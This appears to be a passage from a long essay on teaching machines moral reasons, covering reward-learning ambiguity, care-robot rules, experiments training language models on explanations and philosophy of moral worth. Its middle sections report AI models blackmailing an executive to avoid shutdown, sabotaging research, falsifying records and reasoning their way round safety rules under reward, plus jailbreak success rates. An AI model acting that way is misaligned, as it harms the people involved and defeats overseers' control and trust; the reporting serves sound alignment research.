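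The utilitarian formula fits on a single line and can be much shorter than a list of verdicts. But whoever writes it has chosen a property, total happiness, and compared options by it, which is what a reasons structure does and is more than recording verdicts. The choice could be mistaken. The formula is also hard to apply, because the robot would have to predict how happy each option would make everyone. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern raised this kind of difficulty at Dagstuhl. Fisher and colleagues report that his discussion group agreed that a theory for machines cannot assume complete information or unlimited computing power.

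The remaining possibility is to give the robot some of the verdicts and have it work out the rest.

### Agreement so far and agreement in every case

Suppose there are only 20 possible cases and the answer in each is yes or no. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, complete sets of verdicts. If we know the correct answer in 12 cases, the other eight could each still be yes or no, so 2⁸ = 256 complete sets remain. For each of those eight cases, the verdict is yes in 128 of the remaining sets and no in the other 128. The 12 known answers, taken alone, are therefore no evidence about any of the others.

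We can't get any further without an assumption about how the cases are related. Suppose they come in five kinds, and all cases of one kind have the same verdict. Then only 2⁵ = 32 complete sets of verdicts are possible before we look at the known cases. If the 12 known cases include four of the five kinds, just two sets remain. Most of the reduction came from sorting the cases into kinds. If two of the 12 cases were of the same kind but had different verdicts, we would know the sorting was wrong, but finding no such conflict doesn't prove it right.

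Deontically equivalent theories agree about all 20 cases, so a robot would behave identically whichever one it followed. An engineer has to worry about theories that have agreed only on the cases seen so far, because they may disagree about a new case, and the robot's behaviour would then depend on which one it had learned.

Suppose engineers train a care robot on a million cases in which patients ask for things that are good for them. A thirsty man asks for water, a woman who is cold asks for a blanket, and the correct answer is always to bring it. Both *do what the patient asks* and *do what is best for the patient* fit every case. Then Ruth refuses her heart tablet. She understands what it is for, and she would be better off if she took it. Under the first rule, the robot would take the tablet away. Under the second, it could crush the tablet into her yoghurt.

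| Case | Do what the patient asks | Do what is best for the patient | Do what the patient asks if they understand the consequences, and otherwise what is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thirsty man asks for water | Bring it | Bring it | Bring it |
| Ruth understands the tablet and refuses it | Take it away | Crush it into her food | Take it away |
| A confused patient refuses the same tablet | Take it away | Crush it into their food | Crush it into their food |

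Another million cases like the ones in training would not help, because all three rules fit those too. The usual way of testing a trained system, on cases set aside from training, would not help either, because a robot that had learned any of the three rules would get a perfect score. Which rule it learns depends on the training method, and perhaps on which feature is easier to detect. A spoken request is easier to recognise than what is good for a person, so a robot might learn to follow requests.

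If Ruth has the right to refuse, the correct verdict about her case would rule out *do what is best for the patient*, but it would not decide between the other two rules. A verdict about the confused patient would decide between them, but someone could then propose a fourth rule with an exception for infectious diseases. Well-chosen cases eliminate rules much faster than typical ones, though no case can distinguish between rules that give the same verdict on it.

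The three rules differ only about intermediate reasons, particularly whether a request matters when granting it would be bad for the person who makes it. A utilitarian and a contractualist might both want the robot to respect Ruth's refusal, the utilitarian because people live better when they control their own treatment, and the contractualist because Ruth could reasonably reject a principle that let others drug her in secret.

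### Learning goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem for more than twenty years. In *reinforcement learning*, a *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour that maximises it. Researchers can use it to work out what an animal or a person is trying to achieve, or to give a machine a goal when nobody can write one down. Behaviour corresponds roughly to verdicts, and the reward function to the reasons behind them.

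More than one reward function usually fits the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward function which gives every action the same number fits any behaviour, because no action earns more than another. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. These examples are trivial, but two quite different goals can also lead to the same behaviour, as the care robot's rules do. Ng and Russell already acknowledged the problem in the 2000 paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

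Behaviour is often worse evidence than explicit verdicts. If a nurse may bring either tea or coffee and always brings tea, an observer can't tell whether coffee would have been wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of a perfect agent does not generally reveal which actions are best unless the agent sometimes takes each of the best ones. A rightness function avoids this problem because R(K) contains every permissible option.

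People also make mistakes. An exhausted nurse may skip the check, and a robot that assumes nurses always do what is best will conclude that the check is not worth doing. Skalse and Abate show that a method which assumes perfect behaviour is not guaranteed to tolerate departures from that assumption. Methods that assume people make random errors can tolerate being wrong about how random the errors are. The engineers could ask the nurse whether it was right to skip the check, but they would then be collecting verdicts again.

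### When the ambiguity is harmless

Often it doesn't matter which of the reward functions that fit its data a machine has learned. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition. Let r* be the true reward function. For any reward function r, let f(r) be the data it would produce, such as an expert's demonstrations, and let g(r) be what we want to compute from it, such as the best way to behave. With enough data, a reasonable learning method will end up with some r for which f(r) = f(r*). The ambiguity is harmless if every such r also satisfies g(r) = g(r*).

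Most kinds of data meet this condition if the machine will work in the same environment the data came from and we want only the best behaviour there. If a care robot's patients only ever asked for what was good for them, the robot could follow either of the first two rules for as long as it was in use, and no one would notice a difference.

Error-free comparisons of outcomes show which is better, but not by how much. Suppose people tell a robot that full relief from pain is better than partial relief, and that partial relief is better than none. The robot must then choose between a drug that always gives partial relief and one that gives full relief half the time and otherwise does nothing. The ranking doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on *how much* better full relief is. Comparisons by people who make mistakes can be more informative. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes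 are close in value, the robot can use the error rate to infer how close they are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on having unlimited data.

### When the environment changes

Even a small change in the environment can expose a difference between reward functions that used to recommend the same behaviour. Suppose a drug relieves pain half the time, and the robot can either give the drug or call a nurse. Calling a nurse is worth 4. Consider two reward functions for giving the drug:

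| | Reward if the drug works | Reward if it fails | Average when it works 50% of the time | Average when it works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Perverse | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

When the drug works half the time, it averages 5 under both functions, so the robot would give it under either one. Its behavior would not reveal that one function rewards failure. Then the hospital switches to a cheaper drug that works one time in ten. Under the sensible function, the robot would now call a nurse, because calling scores 4 and the drug averages only 1. Under the perverse function, it would still give the drug, because that function rewards failure and the drug usually fails.

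Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen very generally. For any true reward function and any change in how the environment responds to actions, there is another reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly but gives the actions whose effects have changed whatever average rewards one likes. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as they do in the drug example. Skalse and Abate measure how different two reward functions are in the new environment. Some of the functions that fit the original behaviour are as far apart as the measure allows, however slight the change in the environment.

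A change in how much the machine cares about the future can have the same effect. Machines usually *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number to each situation, and suppose we change the original rewards r to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before an action and s′ is the situation after it. Computer scientists call this *potential shaping*. Suppose Φ is 1,000 for being in a certain corridor and 0 for being anywhere else. The robot then gains 900 when it enters the corridor and loses 1,000 when it leaves one step later. The loss comes later, so it counts as 900, and the two cancel. The robot behaves as if neither existed. But if engineers use the same rewards in a robot with a discount factor of 0.95, the loss counts as 950, and the robot will avoid the corridor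 unless going through it brings a benefit worth more than 50. Φ can be as large as we like, so even a tiny change in the discount factor can matter.

These theorems show that badly behaved reward functions fit the data, but not that a learning method would choose one. No engineer would accept a reward function that rewards a robot when a painkiller fails, but ruling it out requires some prior idea of which goals make sense, and the observed behaviour doesn't supply one. Skalse and colleagues note that when the situations a machine can reach are very different from those in its training, what it learns about them depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning method.

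### Recent work on removing the ambiguity

More data from one environment still doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to a broad class of environments, including those with continuous situations and actions. If the starting conditions and dynamics stay fixed, behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events with zero probability under the best behaviour.

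Some researchers have responded by keeping every reward function that fits, instead of picking one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a recent shift in the field. Its own method aims to narrow the possibilities when goals change over time. Such changes make the ambiguity worse because it can arise again at every step. The method assumes that goals change rarely or that a few underlying features account for them. In small simulated grid worlds, the rewards it found were easier to interpret than those from existing methods and transferred better to other environments. Like sorting the 20 cases into five kinds, these assumptions narrow the possibilities, and they could be wrong in the same way.

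Observing behaviour in several environments is a more direct solution. In the drug example, let a be the reward when the drug works and b the reward when it fails. Suppose an expert's choices reveal the average value of giving the drug. When the drug works half the time, the average is 5, so 0.5a + 0.5b = 5, which many pairs of numbers satisfy, including both rows of the table. If we also learn that the average is 1 when the drug works one time in ten, then 0.1a + 0.9b = 1. Only a = 10 and b = 0 satisfy both equations, which rules out the perverse function. If the drug could have three outcomes, two equations would not be enough to determine the rewards.

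Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. They assume that rewards depend on the situation and the action but not on the outcome, and that assumption alone rules out some of the possibilities in the drug example. They study which environments to choose, since demonstrations are expensive. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

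Villin and colleagues' method takes the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the expert's reward function, then repeatedly asks for a demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They measure the learned reward by how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the expert's in the environment where the gap is largest. They prove that this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

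This is encouraging for the care robot, because it suggests that engineers should look for cases like Ruth's, where the candidate rules disagree, and ask people what is right in them. But the method needs a starting list of features that might matter, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. If the engineers left refusals off the list, adding more environments would never teach the robot to respect a refusal as such. The guarantee is also weaker for environments outside the original set, where some error may remain however many demonstrations the expert gives.

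### Whether representing reasons solves the problem

If the difficulty is that verdicts run out, it seems natural to give the machine reasons, which can apply to cases that nobody has judged. An example from the 2017 talk shows how powerful this can be. A guest chooses a sweet from a basket. Three properties matter to the theory:

- a sweet may be *healthy*;
- choosing it is *polite* if it is not the only healthy sweet in the basket;
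- a basket is *vulgar* if it contains a Mars or a Snickers.

From an ordinary basket, the guest should choose a sweet that is both polite and healthy. If there isn't one, politeness takes priority over health. If the basket is vulgar, politeness doesn't matter, and the guest should choose a healthy sweet.

With ten kinds of sweets, there are 1,023 possible baskets, and a list of verdicts needs an entry for each. The reasons structure needs only the three properties, a short ranking of their combinations, and the exception for vulgar baskets. If a shop starts selling an eleventh kind, the list grows to 2,047 entries, but the reasons structure stays the same. The guest only needs to know whether the new sweet is healthy and whether it makes the basket vulgar.

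Suppose that someone learns these reasons from examples, and none of the baskets contains a Mars or a Snickers. They will conclude that politeness has priority over health, which is correct for every basket they have seen. If a host offers them dark chocolate, which is healthy, and white chocolate, which isn't, they will politely leave the only healthy sweet and take the white chocolate. If the host then adds a Mars, they will still leave the dark chocolate, although the theory now requires them to take it.

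Dietrich and List discuss this risk in their 2016 paper on predicting people's choices in new situations. They observe that if we have never seen someone choose among luxury goods, we cannot tell whether the presence of luxury goods would change what that person cares about. They define several ways to extend an explanation from observed choices to new ones. A *cautious* prediction covers only situations whose options have exactly the same properties as those in some observed situation. A *courageous* prediction ignores properties that are irrelevant according to the explanation, so it covers many more situations. Dietrich and List prove that courageous predictions are correct if the same explanation still holds in the new situations and no further features of the situation affect what the person cares about.

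Applied to Ruth's tablet, the cautious method gives no answer, because the training cases never included an option that the patient asked for but that was bad for them. The courageous method gives an answer that depends on the explanation it starts from:

- *Only the patient's request matters.* One option has the relevant property and the other lacks it, just as in training, so the robot should take the tablet away.
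- *Only the patient's good matters.* By the same reasoning, the robot should crush the tablet into her food.
- *Both matter.* In training, one option always had both properties and the other had neither. Ruth's options have one each, so the method gives no answer.

The robot that represents both reasons can't reach a verdict, but it is in the best position because it could detect that the conflict is new to it and ask a person what to do. Robots that had learned only one of the reasons would act without detecting anything unusual. Representing several possible reasons is therefore useful, but a machine that represents a single wrong reason may be worse off than one with a plain list of verdicts, because the list would at least have no entry for Ruth.

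Dietrich and List argue that an explanation that fits past choices only by coincidence is more likely to fail in new situations. That seems right, but it helps only if we can tell which explanations are coincidental. Psychology may let us do this for human choices. For morality, we would have to rely on judgments about the reasons themselves, such as the judgment that a patient's refusal of treatment matters even when accepting it would be better for the patient. People are often surer of that judgment than of what to do about a particular patient.

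A trainer could include such judgments with the verdicts, and researchers have begun to train language models on explanations as well as behaviour. If the care robot's examples included "bring him water, because he asked for it", they would count against the rule of doing whatever is best, even if none of them showed a patient refusing a tablet. But they would not establish whether a request matters in the same way when the patient is confused.

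## Experiments that train models on reasons as well as behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model behaves better when its training examples include reasons. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and were trying to fix a problem the company had reported a year earlier.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which models worked as autonomous agents inside fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model has a goal, such as serving American interests, and learns from the company's email that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can protect its goal by threatening to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the 2026 work, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 per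 cent of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues call these scenarios honeypots, because each offers a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal. They used three, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the misconduct rates across them. Most of the experiments described here started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Anthropic pretrained that model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

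Until then, Anthropic's safety training had been mostly conversations, with almost no cases of the model using software tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar dilemma the model relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one sabotage scenario, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude.

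### Right conduct, with and without more reasoning

The researchers first trained the model on examples of good conduct. They generated scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, collected its responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well, totalling 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). Although the scenarios closely resembled the tests, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

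For the next training sets, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. Again they kept only responses in which the model behaved well, but these contained more reasoning about ethics. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3 per cent. With 85 million tokens of such examples, it fell to about 1 per cent.

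A much smaller set, three million tokens of "difficult advice", did as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypots. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. One user, a security engineer for a power grid, asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold. It suggests finding out why an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019, and keeping human approval for actions that could seriously disrupt service.

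That improvement can't come from copying similar scenarios, since the model was never the one being tempted. But the advice was related to the tests. The researchers generated it by starting with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asking Claude which principles were relevant.

Claude then wrote the dilemmas, improved them, answered them, and rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped the step that improved the dilemmas, misconduct was 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped the rewriting of the answers, it was 19 per cent, little better than with no extra training.

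### Documents, stories and other tests

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution directly. Claude wrote documents about it in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and the researchers trained a model on these before its usual conversational training. Training on the documents together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not mention the test scenarios.

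A story can show why a character acts as well as what the character does. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents, which reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. The researchers do not know whether this psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

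A model that behaves well on honeypots might have learned only to handle honeypots. Training on the honeypot examples did not improve scores on Anthropic's automated assessment of a broader range of misconduct, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the experimental models. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer training.

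An independent test, *AM-Bench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It found misconduct in about 7 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.2 per cent for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in many ways besides their training on reasons, so this is weak evidence about what caused the drop. Sonnet 4.5 also offered a justification in nearly all the cases where it misbehaved.

The original scenarios have become less useful for comparing methods. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four recent models, none of the models took the harmful action. The scenarios had been public long enough for developers to train against them. Anthropic has found agents misbehaving in other ways in new simulations, including by altering records or hiding a change to code.

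### What differed besides the reasons

In the main comparison, "reasoning" means the explanation the model gives the user. Kutasov and colleagues switched off the internal reasoning that newer models can produce before answering, so the experiment did not train that reasoning directly. The explanation may not reflect what caused the model's choice.

The weaker examples also included reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, produced without extra instructions, a model that inspects damaged ships could sabotage a rival system. It refuses on both moral and practical grounds, because sabotage "would compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks." In the corresponding example from the better set, a model could falsify performance data. It discusses its obligations at greater length, and it also plans to document the problem, state its objection and look for a proper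 channel. So a model trained on the better set could have learned a more useful course of action as well as better reasons.

The rewriting step has the same ambiguity. Answers to requests for advice normally include reasons, so the first drafts probably did too. The jump from about 1 to 19 per cent shows that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, but not how much the reasons contributed, because Claude could also change the recommendation, tone and level of detail while rewriting.

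To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could keep the acts and the length of the examples the same and vary only the explanation. One model would learn to refuse to blackmail Kyle because threats are a way of controlling people, and another would learn the same refusal followed by equally long remarks about email formatting. If both improved equally, the reasons would not explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues describe no condition with irrelevant or mistaken reasons, and they don't compare a utilitarian explanation of a refusal with a contractualist one.

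Another of their findings suggests that variety accounts for part of the benefit. They took ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools the model did not need, and varied the background instructions. Reinforcement learning on this mixture improved honeypot scores faster than training on the original conversations did, even though they had added no explanation of why anything was wrong.

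### Sound refusals with flawed reasoning

An earlier experiment comes closer to pairing right conduct with bad reasoning. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless requests, and varied the reasoning that came before the refusals. The table gives the average success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers.

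| Reasoning in the training examples | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Long, as another model wrote it | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| Long, with better instructions | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Short | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| A checklist of harms | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| None | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

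Training on the unedited long reasoning worked badly even though a filter had judged the responses safe. In about two-thirds of the filtered examples, the model that generated the reasoning rejected the harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, but wavered over harmless details, such as whether to adopt a persona the user had asked for. Zhang and colleagues removed examples with any of the other kinds of flaw they had identified, but the 7B model became no safer. When they also removed the wavering examples, the attack success rate fell from 45 to 21 per cent. The final refusals were acceptable in both cases, so the accompanying reasoning affected what the model learned.

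However, more elaborate reasoning did not help. The checklist, which had the model compare each request with eight categories of harm, worked about as well as the best long reasoning. A checklist gives an intermediate reason, such as that a request involves violence, but doesn't explain why violence is wrong.

Training on refusals with no reasoning did worse than training on the checklist for three models. For the fourth, Qwen3 14B, it gave the best protection, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64 to 26 per cent. *R1-ACT* (2025) likewise found that training on refusals without structured reasoning made a model safer but considerably worse at reasoning tasks. Since these models normally reason before answering, some of the damage may come from training them on blank reasoning rather than from the lack of moral reasons.

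Results on non-moral tasks are also mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on explanations and found only one that consistently beat training on correct answers alone. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that explanations helped considerably on some difficult tasks but helped less, or even distracted the model, on easier ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Rewarding them only for correct judgments made their reasons more superficial. Training them on the reasons as well brought their reasons closer to human ones, by 12 percentage points on familiar material but only 1.4 on a different kind of material.

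### The same rules with different reasons

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) kept a set of rules fixed and varied the reason for following them. They wrote three constitutions for a small open model, each with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The untrained model has neither of the last two preferences, so they make it easy to see whether the training worked.

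The first constitution gave no reasons. The second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-America one. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked why they had made a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

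Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three resisted at first, but by the end they were about as harmful as one another and as a model that had never learned a constitution. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution did this before 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Models that had a reason for the rule against harm were no less likely to argue that the rules did not apply.

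The result comes from one model, with one round of training for each constitution. National advantage is also a poor reason to avoid harm, since it gives little ground for refusing a harmful request that nobody else will hear about. Khursheed and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Li and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. Li's group did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. Reasons might therefore help a model apply its training to new cases without protecting it from later training that rewards the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues similarly do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating.

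### Examples that fit two motives

Typical examples often fit several rules, as with the care robot that could learn either to follow requests or to do what is best. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a version of this problem and tried to solve it with text about motives. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest recent assignments. In 8,192 training examples, both policies selected the same crew.

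The examples were consistent with both following the charter and maximising profit. Before seeing them, one model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. When the two policies later conflicted, each model usually followed the one described in its documents. The first followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

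The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. They treat this as a weakness of the documents, which it is for a developer whose data contain a few mistakes. But those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished between the policies, so it makes sense for a learner to give them far more weight than the rest.

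They also tested whether documents can teach a rule that the examples never demonstrate. The charter had seven clauses, and in this experiment the examples covered five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time after training on the documents and 19 per cent without them. A smaller model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions.

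OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a more discouraging result. The company trained one model on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that chose well, including why they avoided the alternative, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. It then trained both on mathematics and coding, without any safety training. The two did about equally well on most conversational tests, and usually better than a model trained on neither set of documents. On tests of autonomous behaviour, all three had similar average scores, though the model trained on good choices did better on blackmail. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject may have mattered more than whether the AIs in the documents behaved well. Anthropic's more positive results came from different documents and from models that also received safety training.

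### Reasons from rival moral theories

None of these experiments gives models different ultimate reasons for the same moral verdicts. An and Du (2025) did something similar in *MoralReason*, training three copies of a small model, one each on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning. Each copy earned up to three points for choosing the act its theory favoured and up to two for using words associated with that theory. On new dilemmas, the score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and for deontological choices from 0.21 to 0.66, where 1 means the choices fit that theory alone. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement.

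But An and Du used only dilemmas where the theories disagree. They left out cases where the theories agree. For example, all three favour shooting an armed man if that is the only way a police officer can stop him from killing someone. Training on such cases would show whether a model's reasons matter when its verdicts are the same. Researchers could train one model on utilitarian explanations of the agreed verdicts and another on deontological explanations, then test both on dilemmas where the theories disagree. If both models made the same choices, the explanations would have had no effect beyond that of the verdicts.

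### Reasons in published constitutions

Companies already have to decide which reasons to give their models. Anthropic's constitution favours explanation and judgment over a long list of rules, though it keeps some absolute prohibitions. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the constitution acknowledges that rules are predictable and easy to check, but warns that following them rigidly can lead to bad outcomes in situations nobody anticipated.

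The constitution also gives reasons for its priorities. In a passage that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety ahead of its other ethical values, mainly because the attempt to give Claude good values might fail. A model could recognise from this reason, but not from the ranking alone, that feeling sure of its own values is not enough to set the priority aside.

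Anthropic is more interested in Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context" than in its "ethical theorizing", and does not ask it to find the correct moral theory. The constitution gives many intermediate reasons but relies little on what ultimately justifies them.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which also contains general objectives, prohibitions and ways to resolve conflicts. According to Anthropic, OpenAI uses a method called deliberative alignment to shape training with its principles. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that this method trains a model to identify the policies relevant to a request and reason about them before answering. The model thus learns to treat a policy as a reason, but it learns why the policy exists only if its training text includes the rationale. One of OpenAI's tests measures verdicts by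 checking whether a reply complies with a particular clause of the Model Spec.

Knowing why a policy exists would be most useful when two policies conflict. The Anthropic researchers found contradictions and ambiguities in the specification they examined. Suppose one clause requires a model to answer medical questions fully and another forbids it from helping people hurt themselves. A question about overdoses falls under both. The clauses alone do not settle how the model should answer a nurse, but the purpose of the second clause might.

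## Whether acting rightly requires acting for the right reasons

Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges his customers, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepted that this is the right thing to do, but few people would praise the shopkeeper for it. His fair dealing lacks *moral worth*, which is the credit an agent deserves for a right act and depends on why the agent did it.

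On a widely shared view, acting rightly does not require acting for the right reasons, and philosophers who disagree about what makes acts right can agree on this. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, quotes the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought that a motive does not affect the morality of an act but greatly affects our estimation of the agent. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, imagines an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward, and says that the rescue has no moral worth but is not wrong. The harder questions are what it takes to deserve credit for acting rightly, and whether it matters if a machine can't deserve it.

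Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper would deserve no credit even if an invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to fair dealing. It would still be an accident, in the relevant sense, that he acted well. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. If Arpaly is right, engineers could make a machine's conduct perfectly reliable without giving it what the shopkeeper lacks.

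### Two accounts of moral worth

Arpaly holds that people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who charged fair prices because he didn't want to take advantage of people who trusted him would qualify. Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). The main alternative is that people deserve credit when they do something *because it is right*. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge* (2016), Sliwa holds that this takes both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right.

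The usual test case is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave escape is stealing. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to do it. When the opportunity comes, he can't go through with it, and he concludes that he is weak and bad.

Arpaly thinks Huck may deserve praise, depending on what stopped him from turning Jim in. If he was merely squeamish about seeing a man in chains, he did the right thing by accident. But the time he spent with Jim may have led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never put this into words. In that case he helped because of Jim's personhood, which is part of what made it right to help.

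If credit requires doing an act because it is right, Huck is harder to praise, since he is sure that his act is wrong. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) defends Kant by arguing that Huck is implicitly committed to the principle of humanity. That may let Kantians praise Huck, but it gives up much of what made their account distinctive. If someone can act from duty while sincerely believing that he is violating it, acting from duty is very close to responding to the reasons that make an act right.

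Arpaly uses another case to challenge the view that a desire to do right is enough to deserve credit. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains only because he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing but deserves no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her. Sliwa's account is probably consistent with this verdict. Ron's belief that he must not kill Tamara is true, but he inferred it from a false principle, so it is doubtful that he *knows* it.

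In *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, Portmore argues that both accounts give credit too easily. Two doctors, Slice and Patch, could together save a patient who will die unless they remove his tumour that afternoon. Only Slice can cut and only Patch can stitch, and if either operates alone, the patient will die in agony. Both want the patient to die, and each has decided to go golfing whatever the other does. Since neither will come to the hospital, each ought to stay away. Suppose each also cares about doing what is obligatory, or about whatever feature makes acts obligatory, and goes golfing for that reason. Both accounts then seem to give the doctors credit for leaving their patient to die.

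Portmore concludes that credit requires appropriate concern for the things that ultimately matter, such as the patient. He applies the same test to Huck, who acted rightly partly by luck if he would have helped Jim even knowing that Jim planned to murder several children.

There are ways to resist this conclusion. Arpaly holds that people deserve more praise the stronger their moral concern, and the doctors' concern is too weak to make either of them offer to operate. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, defends accounts like Arpaly's by appealing to reasons that hold only under certain conditions. Slice has a reason to stay away only if Patch won't come. A doctor responding to that reason would care whether Patch was coming, and Slice doesn't.

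### Acting well on someone else's advice

Nadia has just started work at the care home where Walter lives. Walter's son calls to ask what the doctor said about his father. An experienced colleague tells Nadia that it would be wrong to answer, so she declines. Her colleague is right, because Walter has asked the staff to keep his medical information private, but Nadia doesn't know this and doesn't ask why.

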